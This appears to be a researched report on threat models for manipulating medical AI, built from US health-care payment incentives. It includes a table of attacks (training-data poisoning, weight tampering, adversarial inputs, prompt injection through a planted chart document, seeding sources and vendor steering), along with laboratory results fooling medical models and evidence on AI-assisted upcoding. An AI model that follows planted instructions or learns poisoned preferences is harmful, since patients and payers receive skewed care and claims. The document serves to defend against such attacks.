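# Who gains from manipulating medical AI: threat models built from financial motives, and the defences they favour

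## How health care is paid for, where AI enters, and how a model can be manipulated

Medical AI is software that produces a judgement or a document in the course of care, such as a draft clinic note, a billing code, a reading of a scan, or advice to approve or refuse a treatment. Many of these outputs help decide what somebody gets paid, so a hospital, an insurer or a drug company can have a financial reason to prefer one output over another. A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, why, with what access, and to what effect. Writing one for medical AI requires some knowledge of how money moves through health care, because the motives arise there. Most of the public evidence on those motives comes from the United States, where the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, shape much of what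 hospitals and insurers do.

### One hospital stay, from note to payment

A 74-year-old woman with high blood pressure spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. Her doctors and nurses write notes throughout her stay. After she leaves, a coder (a person or a program) turns the notes into standard codes: one principal diagnosis (the main problem that required the stay), up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures. The hospital puts the codes on a claim and sends it to her insurer, which checks it and then pays, reduces or refuses it.

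If she has traditional Medicare, the government pays a price it set in advance. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains the calculation in the November 2025 revision of *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024). Medicare assigns the stay to one of 772 diagnosis groups. Each group has a weight that reflects how costly such patients usually are, and the payment is roughly a national base rate multiplied by that weight. The base rate for operating costs in fiscal 2027 is $6,848.98, according to the *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* from IHA, a hospital association. Medicare then adjusts the payment for local wages, teaching duties and the share of low-income patients.

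Secondary diagnoses affect payment because Medicare splits most conditions into two or three groups according to whether the patient also had a complication or another illness, and how serious it was. Suppose pneumonia alone has a weight of 0.8 and pneumonia with a major complication has a weight of 1.3 (both weights are invented). Multiplying each by the base rate gives payments of $5,479 and $8,904. One line in the notes about respiratory failure, once coded, therefore adds about $3,400.

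The hospital gains from that line and Medicare loses. The patient has little reason to check the claim, since she owes the same deductible either way ($1,676 in 2025). If she had respiratory failure, the higher payment is correct, because sicker patients cost more to treat. If she did not, the hospital has upcoded, which means billing for a more serious condition or a costlier service than the facts support. The claim looks the same in both cases, so an auditor has to check the notes, the test results or the patient to tell them apart.

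Whoever checks the claim for an insurer has the opposite incentive, because removing the complication saves the insurer money whether or not the patient had it. Once the payment group is set, the hospital keeps whatever it does not spend, so a shorter stay is more profitable. Medicare therefore reduces the payment when a hospital transfers certain patients elsewhere unusually early.

### What each payment rule rewards

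Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays separately for each visit, test or procedure. Providers earn more by delivering more services, or costlier versions of the same service, such as an office visit billed at a higher level of complexity. Americans also call traditional Medicare "fee-for-service Medicare", even though it pays hospitals largely by rates fixed in advance. MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026) puts hospital spending in traditional Medicare, including what patients paid, at $185 billion in 2024.

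Payment by diagnosis group, the rule in the pneumonia example, rewards a severe diagnosis and a cheap stay.

Risk adjustment pays a health plan more for members whose records show more illness. It is used in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide Medicare benefits for a monthly payment from the government. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) reports that 55 percent of eligible people were in such plans in 2025, and that the plans were paid $494 billion in 2024. Medicare multiplies a base amount by a risk score calculated from age, sex, diagnoses and a few other facts. If the base amount were $1,000 a month, raising the score from 1.0 to 1.2 would bring the plan another $2,400 a year, whether or not it provided any extra treatment.

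Plans in Medicare Advantage record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) attributes this partly to more thorough documentation and partly to fraudulent data, and notes that the available data are often not enough to separate the causes. Anyone who uses a coding tool's diagnosis totals to judge whether it records real diagnoses or false ones will face the same difficulty.

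Prior authorization is an insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay. It can prevent useless care, and *Administrative AI* (2026), a Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) report on a workshop with hospital, insurance and technology leaders, cites estimates that it cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. But insurers apply it inconsistently. Four large insurers between them require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes, and all four require it for only 3 percent of those codes. Insurers initially deny about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal 12 percent of denials and win 82 percent of those appeals. They presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so that rate can't be applied to all denials.

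Under the last two rules, a Medicare Advantage insurer earns more when its members' records make them look sicker, and keeps more of that money when they receive less treatment. Whether it wants high or low numbers from an AI tool therefore depends on what the tool is used for, and an assessor who assumes the same answer for every tool will get some of them wrong.

### The tools now in use

Software is used at each of these steps. The furthest along is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and sometimes the billing codes. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), Ilana Graetz and a colleague at Emory University studied hospitals that use records software from Epic, the largest American supplier. By June 2025, 62.6 percent of these hospitals belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing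 one. Epic's customers make up 42.4 percent of US hospitals, so this amounts to 1,744 of the country's 6,561 hospitals, and the study did not cover those that don't use Epic. Three products accounted for more than 80 percent of the installations, so a default setting in any one of them would affect a great many notes.

Other AI tools help health systems turn clinical notes into payment. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a market-research survey of executives at 120 health systems. Of these systems, 68 percent used AI for note-taking, 43 percent used it to improve documentation (typically by finding gaps in the record that affect coding) and 36 percent used it for coding itself. A quarter had software that predicts which claims an insurer will deny, and about a fifth had software that drafts appeals.

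Insurers have their own programs, which sort prior authorization requests, compare them with coverage policy and review claims. Several people at the PHTI workshop described "bot wars", in which providers' and insurers' systems send each other more and more automated messages. A federal rule will speed up these exchanges by requiring Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer to accept and answer authorization requests electronically from January 1, 2027.

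Doctors also ask AI clinical questions. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation, surveyed physicians in early 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39 percent said they used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13 percent in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81 percent includes the 9 percent who were unsure which tools their practice had, and 72 percent used at least one. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, a company that sells software to doctors, said they used AI daily.

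The use of imaging models, which flag suspected disease on X-rays, scans and photographs, is harder to measure from these surveys. The closest category in the AMA results is "assistive diagnosis", at 17 percent, which includes more than imaging.

The figures for health systems and physicians differ because a system counts as a user of scribes if some of its doctors have one. Only 28 percent of individual physicians told the AMA that they used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. For a threat model, the physician figures are the better guide to how many decisions a tool is involved in today, and the system figures are the better guide to how many organisations could change its settings.

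### Six ways to manipulate a model

Suppose the woman with pneumonia has gone home, and her doctor asks a clinical question-answering tool which blood-pressure drug to prescribe. A cheap generic would suit her. A company sells a branded pill that works about as well but costs far more, and it wants the tool to name that pill first. The table lists the ways somebody could make that happen.

| Kind of manipulation | What changes | Access it needs | In the blood-pressure tool |
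|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The data from which the model learns | Ability to add or alter training examples | Doctored training records pair the branded pill with good outcomes, and the model learns to prefer it |
| Tampering with weights | The learned numbers inside the model | The model file, or the process that updates it | Someone alters the finished model so that it favours the pill |
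| Input manipulation | The notes, codes, images or documents that a finished model receives | Ability to write or submit what the tool reads | A clinician records an intolerance to the generic that the patient does not have |
| Prompt injection (a form of input manipulation) | Text that a language model reads as data, but which contains instructions that it follows | Ability to place text in something the tool reads | A document in the patient's file tells the model to recommend the pill |
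| Source seeding | Published material that models learn from or look up | Ability to publish | The maker pays for a run of favourable articles, and the tool cites them |
| Steering | Instructions, thresholds, rules or paid placement | Control that the operator or supplier already has | The software vendor ranks the pill first because the maker pays it to |

The operator, in the last row, is the organisation that configures and runs the tool: a hospital, an insurer or a software vendor.

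The doctor sees much the same thing in all six cases, a plausible recommendation for a real drug, but the evidence of manipulation is in different places. A false intolerance is in the patient's chart, where a colleague could see it and ask the patient about it. Paid articles are public, though the payment may not be. Poisoned training data and altered weights are much harder for a hospital to find, because it usually has neither the data nor an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. Steering leaves a plain record in the tool's settings, but most of those who can read that record are the people who made it.

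Security researchers have put a lot of effort into input manipulation. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on attacks against health AI, found that about 39 percent of 109 studies dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a model err. In an early and influential study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three image classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, and fooled all three, with and without full knowledge of the model. This laboratory result on the image models of 2018 shows that the attack is possible, but not that anyone has a reason to carry it out.

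Their paper's account of financial motives has held up better. They argued that insurers would come to require an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before paying, and that providers and insurers would then both profit from influencing the algorithm. They also suggested that upcoding is arguably already an attack on a payment algorithm, because it often consists of finding the combination of codes that pays best. Each code in such a combination can be true, so a check for false data would not catch it. The same check would miss source seeding that relies on articles that contain no false statements but leave out every unfavourable trial.

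Chang and colleagues list the likely attackers and the access each would have. They judge that insurers and similar organisations may have the strongest financial motive but only limited access to the models, so they would probably need an accomplice. This is true of an insurer that wants to influence a hospital's diagnostic software, but an insurer that runs its own claim-review tool can easily change the threshold for refusal itself. They treat the company that hosts a model mainly as a danger to patients' privacy, and their scheme has no category for an operator that steers its own model.

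Steering need not involve a wrong answer. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) works through a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort, for whom a model gives acid reflux a 52 percent probability and three dangerous causes a combined 30 percent. Weighted by how deadly each cause is, these probabilities give the patient about a 5.6 percent risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. If the software passes on only the most likely label, "reflux", the next program looks up the risk for reflux patients and gets 0.1 percent, and a coverage rule tied to that label may refuse a scan. The paper is about careless design, but an operator that saves money on scans could choose the same design on purpose without changing the model's accuracy score.

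### The two statutes

The United States relies mainly on two federal laws to combat health-care fraud. One of them, the False Claims Act, forbids knowingly submitting a false claim for government money, causing someone else to submit one, or keeping money that is owed back to the government. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. A violator owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

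The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer, pay, ask for or accept anything of value in return for referring patients for goods or services that a federal health programme pays for, or for buying, ordering or recommending them. A claim that results from such a payment also counts as false under the False Claims Act.

In the blood-pressure example, a clinician who invents an intolerance so that Medicare will cover the branded pill risks liability under the False Claims Act. A vendor that takes the maker's money to rank the pill first risks liability under both laws. A maker that publishes one-sided but accurate articles may well have broken neither law.

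### Outsider, user and operator

A threat model depends less on which of the six techniques is used than on the position of the person using it. An outsider attacks a tool that someone else controls, by poisoning its data, breaking in to alter its weights or planting instructions where it will read them. A user manipulates the tool through access their job already gives them, as the clinician does with the false intolerance, or as a billing department does when it words notes to suit a coding program. An operator can set up the tool to serve the operator's own interests without attacking it.

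A party can use money to move from one position to another. The pill's maker is an outsider to the hospital's software, so manipulating it directly would be difficult and illegal, and might not work. If it pays the vendor instead, it gets the operator's control without touching the system. An opioid maker did this with the records company Practice Fusion, which admitted taking the money. The hospital may not know about such a deal, because it is an operator only for the settings it can change and a customer for everything the vendor configures on its own servers.

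## Starting a threat model from motive instead of technical feasibility

Security teams often begin by listing what an attacker could do. For a medical model the list is very long, because researchers have fooled nearly every kind of model they have tried, and the list doesn't show a hospital where to spend its money first. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) traced this difficulty to the traditional picture of security, in which one determined attacker keeps attacking one defender until something works. In this picture, the defender must block every possible attack, gains nothing from a partial defence, and has no grounds for ranking one threat above another.

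Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that this picture can't describe most people's situation. If two million criminals preyed on the world's two billion internet users (his figures), users would outnumber them a thousand to one, and most users ignore most security advice without coming to regular harm. An attacker who wants money has to earn more on average than the attacks cost, including the ones that fail. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This would occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth.

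Herley counts turning access into money among an attacker's costs, and it is often the hardest part. Thieves can steal bank passwords easily, but banks can reverse the transfers, so the thieves need go-betweens to pass the money on, each of whom can be used for only one or two transfers. The same obstacle matters a great deal in health care, where an outsider who corrupts a hospital's coding software earns nothing from the wrong codes, while the hospital can make money from them by submitting the claims. Herley's point about the cost of finding victims applies less well here, since hospitals and insurers are few, large and easy to find.

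### Six steps

The procedure below starts with payment and leaves the technology until late. The example is a hospital buying software to read patients' charts and suggest secondary diagnoses to its coders.

1. List the decisions the tool influences. The coding software affects what the hospital claims for each stay. A diagnosis it adds also remains in the chart, where the next doctor may rely on it.
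2. For each decision, write down who earns more if the answer shifts, in which direction and by how much. In the pneumonia example, with its invented weights, one added complication brought the hospital about $3,400 and cost the payer the same. If the patient belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, the diagnosis may also raise the plan's monthly payment, so her insurer has reasons both to dispute it and to keep it. The software vendor goes on the list too if its fee rises with the hospital's revenue.
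3. Find documented cases of that kind of party acting on that motive. Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, cite the hospital chain Columbia/HCA, which settled a lawsuit in 2000 over billing simple pneumonia as severe pneumonia. The case had nothing to do with AI, but it is evidence about the motive.
4. List the party's access. The hospital chooses the software's settings, and its clinicians write the notes that the software reads. The insurer sees only the claim and whatever records it asks for.
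5. Compare manipulating the tool with the cheaper means the party already has. The hospital can coach its doctors to document more, or have its coders query them about missing diagnoses. It has no use for a sophisticated attack on software whose settings it can change.
6. Estimate the chance of detection and the penalty.

The fifth step, comparing an attack with the other ways to get the same result, usually shortens the list most. A drug company might be able to poison the data a hospital's model learns from, but it also has a sales force and an advertising budget, and it can offer the software vendor money. An assessor who skips this comparison will overrate technically impressive attacks.

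### Four grades of evidence

The third step is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. That evidence includes convictions, lawsuits, laboratory results and speculation, so we use four grades to separate them.

Conduct counts as proved or admitted if a court has found that it happened or the party has acknowledged it, as Practice Fusion did. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Leder-Luis and Malani explain that the civil False Claims Act requires a lower standard of proof and that the conduct need not be as deliberate.

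Conduct counts as alleged if it appears in an indictment, a civil complaint, a whistleblower's account or a press investigation but nobody has yet established it. Companies often settle fraud cases without admitting anything, and the accusations in those cases remain allegations however large the payment. If a company admits some of the facts in a settlement, only those facts move up a grade.

An attack is experimental if researchers have made it work in a test, and hypothetical if somebody has only described how it could happen.

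Many threats to medical AI need separate grades for motive and technique, so that a well-proved motive doesn't make a technique nobody has used outside the laboratory seem more credible. A court sentenced a Florida dermatologist to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, which shows that money can tempt a doctor to operate needlessly. A dermatologist who fools an insurer's image model to keep operating is hypothetical, although researchers have fooled image models in the laboratory.

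### When manipulation pays

The sixth step rests on an old piece of economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value the offender puts on a given sum. For somebody to whom every dollar is worth the same, the expression reduces to Y − pf. If the income is a gain G minus a cost C, and F stands for the penalty, the act pays when

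G − C > p × F

Dividing by F gives the break-even probability of detection:

p* = (G − C) / F

If the real chance of detection is below p*, the act makes money on average. Detection counts only if the penalty follows, because an auditor's suspicion alone costs the offender nothing.

Suppose a hospital could gain $1 million by setting its coding software to add complications that the charts don't support, and doing so would cost $100,000. Triple damages under the False Claims Act would come to $3 million, which includes repaying the original $1 million. The break-even probability is $900,000 divided by $3 million, or 30 percent. The table keeps the gain and the cost fixed and varies the penalty. All amounts are illustrative.

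| Situation | Penalty the party expects to pay | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages | $3 million | 30% |
| A settlement at twice the loss | $2 million | 45% |
| Triple damages plus $10,000 for each of 1,000 claims | $13 million | About 7% |
| A company with only $500,000 that anyone can collect | $500,000 | None: it profits even if detection is certain |
| Conduct that breaks no law | $0 | None |

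Triple damages grow with the size of the fraud, so a scheme ten times as large has the same break-even point if its costs also grow tenfold. Per-claim penalties are heaviest for schemes made up of many small claims. The last row applies to a drug maker that publishes accurate but one-sided articles. Detection can't make this unprofitable, so a defender has to reduce the gain instead, for example by choosing a tool that doesn't rely on such articles.

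Real detection rates can be far below 30 percent. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) studied companies that took patients to kidney dialysis by ambulance, often when they could have gone by car. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on such non-emergency rides between 2003 and 2017. Leder-Luis, a co-author who now works for a White House anti-fraud task force, said in *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (2026) that prosecutors pursued about 100 of 3,000 firms. Not all of those firms were cheating, so a guilty firm's risk was higher than 3 percent. But the team's summary in Microeconomic Insights, also titled *Ambulance Taxis*, reports that more than a thousand firms were suspected of overbilling and only a few dozen faced prosecution. Those that lost often paid less than half of what they owed, because a small company could dissolve.

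In 2014 Medicare began requiring proof of medical need before it would pay for these rides. Eliason and colleagues found that rides fell by 68 percent, with no sign of harm to patients. Criminal cases had reduced spending by about 20 percent, and civil cases had no measurable effect. Lawsuits act on p and F, which were both small in this market. The new rule acted mainly on G, because an unjustified ride no longer earned anything.

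Large organisations respond differently because a hospital has buildings and a lawful business to lose. Leder-Luis examined four groups of False Claims Act cases, mostly over hospital billing, that had produced $1.9 billion in settlements. He estimated that they prevented almost $19 billion of further spending over five years. The effect ranged from about 19 times the settlement in one group to roughly nothing in the group about Botox marketing. *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement* (Howard and Leder-Luis, 2026) found that lawsuits over needless admissions from emergency departments cut admission rates by 3.6 percentage points. An assessor should therefore work out separate break-even points for a hospital chain and a small billing company, even if both could manipulate the same tool in the same way.

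The formula treats the organisation as a single decision-maker, but the manager who changes a setting may collect a bonus while the company pays the penalty. It also leaves out attitudes to risk. Becker showed that raising the penalty deters cautious people more than raising the chance of conviction by the same percentage, and that the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk. Leder-Luis and Malani report that scholars also disagree about whether prices or social norms mainly drive health-care fraud. If norms matter much, many parties that would profit from manipulation will still refuse. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing parties than for predicting what any one of them will do.

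AI probably lowers C, since one setting can alter every chart at little extra cost. Its effect on p is harder to guess. *Medicare Home Health Fraud* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that fraudulent home-care agencies tended to have unusually uniform patterns of care. A tool that adds the same diagnosis to thousands of charts could stand out in the same way. But if most hospitals buy their scribes from the same few suppliers, uniform notes will stop looking unusual.

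### Where the approach came from

The argument that the motives behind billing fraud could also lead to attacks on medical AI goes back to a 2018 preprint by Finlayson and colleagues. They adapted a standard image-recognition network to three tasks, using public image collections, and attacked each model in two ways. One attack changed an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The other added a visible patch that worked on any image. In "white-box" tests, they designed the attack on the target model itself. In "black-box" tests, they designed it on a separately trained model of the same type, then tried it on the target. The table shows the share of images that the models classified correctly.

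| Images given to the model | Diabetic eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary medical image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

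Even the weakest attack left the model scoring below the 50 percent or so expected from guessing on these yes-or-no questions. The control shows that covering part of the picture was not enough to cause the collapse. The "black-box" attacker still knew what type of network the target used, which the researchers defended as realistic because most medical image models of the time started from the same few networks.

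They gave several reasons, besides the money, why they thought medicine was unusually exposed. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so a reviewer may be unable to say that a manipulated answer is wrong. Hospitals also replace software slowly, and in 2013 most American hospitals still used disease codes published in 1978. Finally, an insurer could catch a doctor who sent in another patient's picture, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. But that check would miss an altered picture of the right patient.

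Their scenarios were all hypothetical. A dermatologist whose insurer required a model to confirm that surgery was necessary could alter borderline photographs to get that confirmation and be paid for the operation. A company testing a cancer drug could alter chest scans so that a model would measure smaller tumours after treatment. An insurer obliged to cover eye surgery whenever a model found diabetic eye disease could alter mildly positive images to pay for fewer operations.

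A year later Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in the journal *Science*, turned from images to insurance claims. They acknowledged that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge attack in health care, but argued that cruder versions were extremely common. The preprint had already compared upcoding with adversarial attacks, and the article added an example that involved no false statement. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, had advised doctors to bill for component diseases such as high blood pressure rather than for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers tended to refuse that combination.

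*FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019), a commentary published with the article, explained the change of emphasis. Finlayson wrote that most machine learning in the health-care industry was processing claims inside insurance companies, and that he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. He also doubted that doctors would send an insurer a picture of somebody else's mole, but he thought many would be comfortable choosing the most persuasive of several genuine photographs. This is the kind of easier method that the fifth step is meant to identify. He recommended asking, for any system, whether the people who run the algorithm and the people who send it data have conflicting incentives.

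The predictions about claims have largely come true, now that insurers review claims with software and many health systems use AI to code them. But there seems to be no public record of anyone altering a scan to manipulate a payer's or a regulator's model. In every scenario, someone feeds misleading data to a model that hasn't been tampered with. The scenarios leave out the possibility of paying the company that runs the model to change it, as happened at Practice Fusion.

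In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) argued that treating the doctor as the likely attacker adopts the insurer's point of view. A doctor who words a note so that an algorithm will approve a treatment may be committing fraud, or may be correcting the algorithm's mistake for a patient who needs the treatment. The two look identical if nobody knows the right answer. Slee also argued that the *Science* article largely neglected what insurers themselves might do. This criticism fits that article better than the preprint, which did include a dishonest insurer. Assessors who work for an insurer or a hospital should therefore apply the six steps to their own employer as well.

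### Where motive misleads

A motive alone is weak evidence. Every American hospital that Medicare pays by diagnosis group would earn more by exaggerating its patients' illnesses, yet a study of Medicare audits that Leder-Luis and Malani cite found signs of upcoding in 0.5 percent of hospital stays and 2.5 percent of physician services. Audits miss things, but far fewer parties act on a motive than have one. A party with a strong motive but no access to the tool, either directly or through somebody it could pay, belongs near the bottom of the list.

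Feasibility without motive is an even poorer guide to which attacks will happen. When Finlayson wrote, researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but he saw few people who wanted to. Ordinary cybercriminals are also selective. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams tested their predictions on two million attack signatures and found that mass attackers mostly use easy vulnerabilities, prefer one for each version of a program and are slow to adopt new ones.

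Researchers who test attacks on medical language models seldom consider who would gain from them. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* names drug companies and health-care providers among those who might exploit such attacks. In one of its examples, a manipulated model recommends ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. That would be dangerous, but ibuprofen is a cheap generic, so it is hard to see who would pay for that advice. In another, the model suggests MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, and somebody would at least be paid for the scan. Both results count equally in the experiment, but asking who would gain quickly shows the difference between them.

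Relying on documented cases introduces a bias, because the record contains what prosecutors chose to pursue. If a patient qualifies for expensive care and the provider delivers and bills for cheap care, the patient may suffer but the insurer loses nothing. Leder-Luis and Malani note that the authorities rarely if ever prosecute this as fraud. A tool that steers patients towards too little treatment will therefore have few precedents even if the practice is common, so an assessor should not treat the shortage of cases as evidence that the risk is low. Evidence about under-treatment is more likely to come from appeals, patients' lawsuits and medical studies.

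Some attackers don't want money. The second step would miss a hostile government, or an employee with a grudge who poisons a model's training data. Such attackers need a separate list, ordered by how much harm they could do and how easily they could get in. Herley accepts that blocking every known attack remains the right aim in high-assurance settings. Software that controls a drug pump or a radiation machine is a good candidate for that approach, regardless of who would profit from an attack.

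## Providers and health plans that gain from higher billing

A wrong answer from an AI tool turns into money fastest in billing. A hospital that records one more complication, or a Medicare Advantage plan that records one more chronic disease, can collect more without changing anyone's treatment. Fraud cases documented this motive long before hospitals had language models. Most of the evidence that AI is now used for this purpose dates from 2026 and comes from insurers, who pay the bills. Hospitals dispute nearly all of it.

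### What one more diagnosis is worth to a hospital

With the invented weights used earlier, one added complication brought the pneumonia patient's hospital about $3,400. The yearly sum depends on how many stays change group:

yearly gain = admissions × share of stays moved up × difference in weight × base rate

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 Medicare admissions a year, and its coding software adds a payment-raising complication to 2 percent of them. The hospital would collect an extra $3,424 for each of those 200 stays, or about $685,000 a year. Everything in this example except the base rate is assumed. The hospital treats no extra patients for the money, so nearly all of it is profit after paying for the software. At a profit margin of 3 percent, the hospital would need about $23 million of new business to earn as much.

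Many added diagnoses, such as a second complication of the same rank, don't change a hospital's payment, because Medicare sets the severity tier by the most serious secondary diagnosis that counts. The extra revenue comes from charts that are one diagnosis short of a higher tier. A hospital that cared about revenue and not about complete records would aim its software at those charts and ignore the rest, so its new diagnoses would cluster where they change the payment.

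Sellers of these tools advertise the revenue they bring in. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) collected some of these claims in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. One company says its ambient scribe brings hospitals an extra $13,000 a year per clinician. Another promises a five-to-one return on its coding software from the first day, with no change to how staff work. These advertisements show what the sellers think hospitals want to buy, though they are poor evidence of what the products earn.

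### What a sicker-looking member is worth to a health plan

A diagnosis that adds 0.15 to a member's risk score would bring a Medicare Advantage plan another $1,800 a year at the base amount of $1,000 a month used earlier. Both the 0.15 and the $1,000 are invented. A plan with 100,000 members that added such a diagnosis to 5 percent of them would collect another $9 million a year.

A diagnosis can count towards the score without a hospital stay, but a clinician who saw the patient has to record it. Even a permanent condition drops out of the score unless it is recorded again each year. Plans therefore have an honest reason to search charts for missing diagnoses. The same search also finds doubtful ones, and the plan earns as much from those.

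Medicare cuts every plan's risk scores by the same percentage to account for heavier coding. Because the cut doesn't depend on how aggressively a plan codes, it barely changes what the plan gains by adding one more diagnosis, and it leaves plans that code cautiously worse off.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites MedPAC's estimate of $40 billion in extra payments from coding for 2025. That equals about 8 percent of what the plans received in 2024. The association, which represents hospitals, attributes the sum to upcoding, but MedPAC attributes part of the heavier coding to more thorough documentation.

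Court cases give a better idea of the methods. In January 2026 affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which both insures patients and provides their care, agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims by the Justice Department. The department alleged that Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then pressed doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, sometimes months later. The American Hospital Association points to two more cases from 2026. Aetna settled upcoding allegations for $117.7 million in March, and Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare in May, accusing it of defrauding the state's Medicaid programme of $100 million.

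Kaiser allegedly found diagnoses that nobody had billed and prompted clinicians to accept them. This conduct predates today's language models, but chart-reading software now routinely performs both steps. Honest plans also use these steps, but they bill only for conditions that the patient had and the clinician dealt with at the visit.

### What insurers found in 2026

In March 2026, Wennberg and colleagues published a study of hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, covering commercial health plans with about 62 million members. The results don't describe Medicare. The researchers work with Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers.

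The researchers kept only the diagnosis groups that have more than one severity tier, and counted a stay as complex if the hospital billed it in a higher tier. They compared actual spending with what the stays would have cost if the share of complex cases had remained at its 2022–2023 level. Inpatient spending per member rose about 9 percent between 2023 and 2024, and they attributed roughly a fifth of the rise to heavier coding.

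In the tenth of hospitals where the share of complex stays grew fastest, it rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. In the other hospitals it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. At the invented prices in the earlier example, a rise of 13 percentage points on 10,000 admissions would be worth about $4.5 million a year.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers chose the first group for its growth, so it was bound to show a large rise. It also started below the others, so some of the rise may have been catching up. But catching up does not explain why these hospitals' figures overtook the rest at the end of 2023 and kept rising.

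The study then examined anaemia after childbirth because its treatment would show in the claims. This anaemia follows heavy bleeding and sometimes requires a blood transfusion. The study grouped hospitals for this comparison by how much their use of the anaemia code had grown.

| Share of maternity stays | Second quarter of 2022 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia code, hospitals where its use grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
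| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia code, all other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, all other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, transfusion rates rose by half from a very low level, while the anaemia codes tripled. Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as relatively flat, although they did rise in this group. They estimate that the anaemia code alone added $22 million to spending on maternity stays.

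One insurer had an obstetrician review charts from a hospital system where the share of maternity stays coded for anaemia had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. The insurer found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. This is the most direct evidence of unsupported diagnoses in the dispute, but it covers only one system, chosen because it was among the most extreme in the country, and the reviewer worked for the insurer, which pays the claims.

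These claims data don't show which hospitals used AI. The study links AI use to the increase in billing by timing, citing surveys of hospitals and press releases about new installations. It also cites research that found hospitals billing for more severe cases between 2012 and 2019, well before they had generative AI. The tools may have sped up an existing trend, and the study can't show how much of the increase would have happened without them.

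In September the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association published a larger estimate. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reported that more complex billing for hospital stays cost the association's insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, or about 70 percent. Between early 2023 and late 2025, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55 percent among patients having major bowel surgery, and recorded acid overload rose by 33 percent. The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the total comes to less than $5 per person a year.

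The September figure, which covers inpatient care only, does not match the estimates that accompanied the March study. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports those estimates as $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care over about three years.

The September analysis has the same gap as the March one. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) notes that the association named no hospitals or vendors and did not establish that any particular diagnosis was improper. Luke Chalker, who runs data science at the association, accepted that several factors contribute to heavier coding and said AI tools were "playing a role". His claim is much weaker than the headlines, which attributed the whole $942 million to AI.

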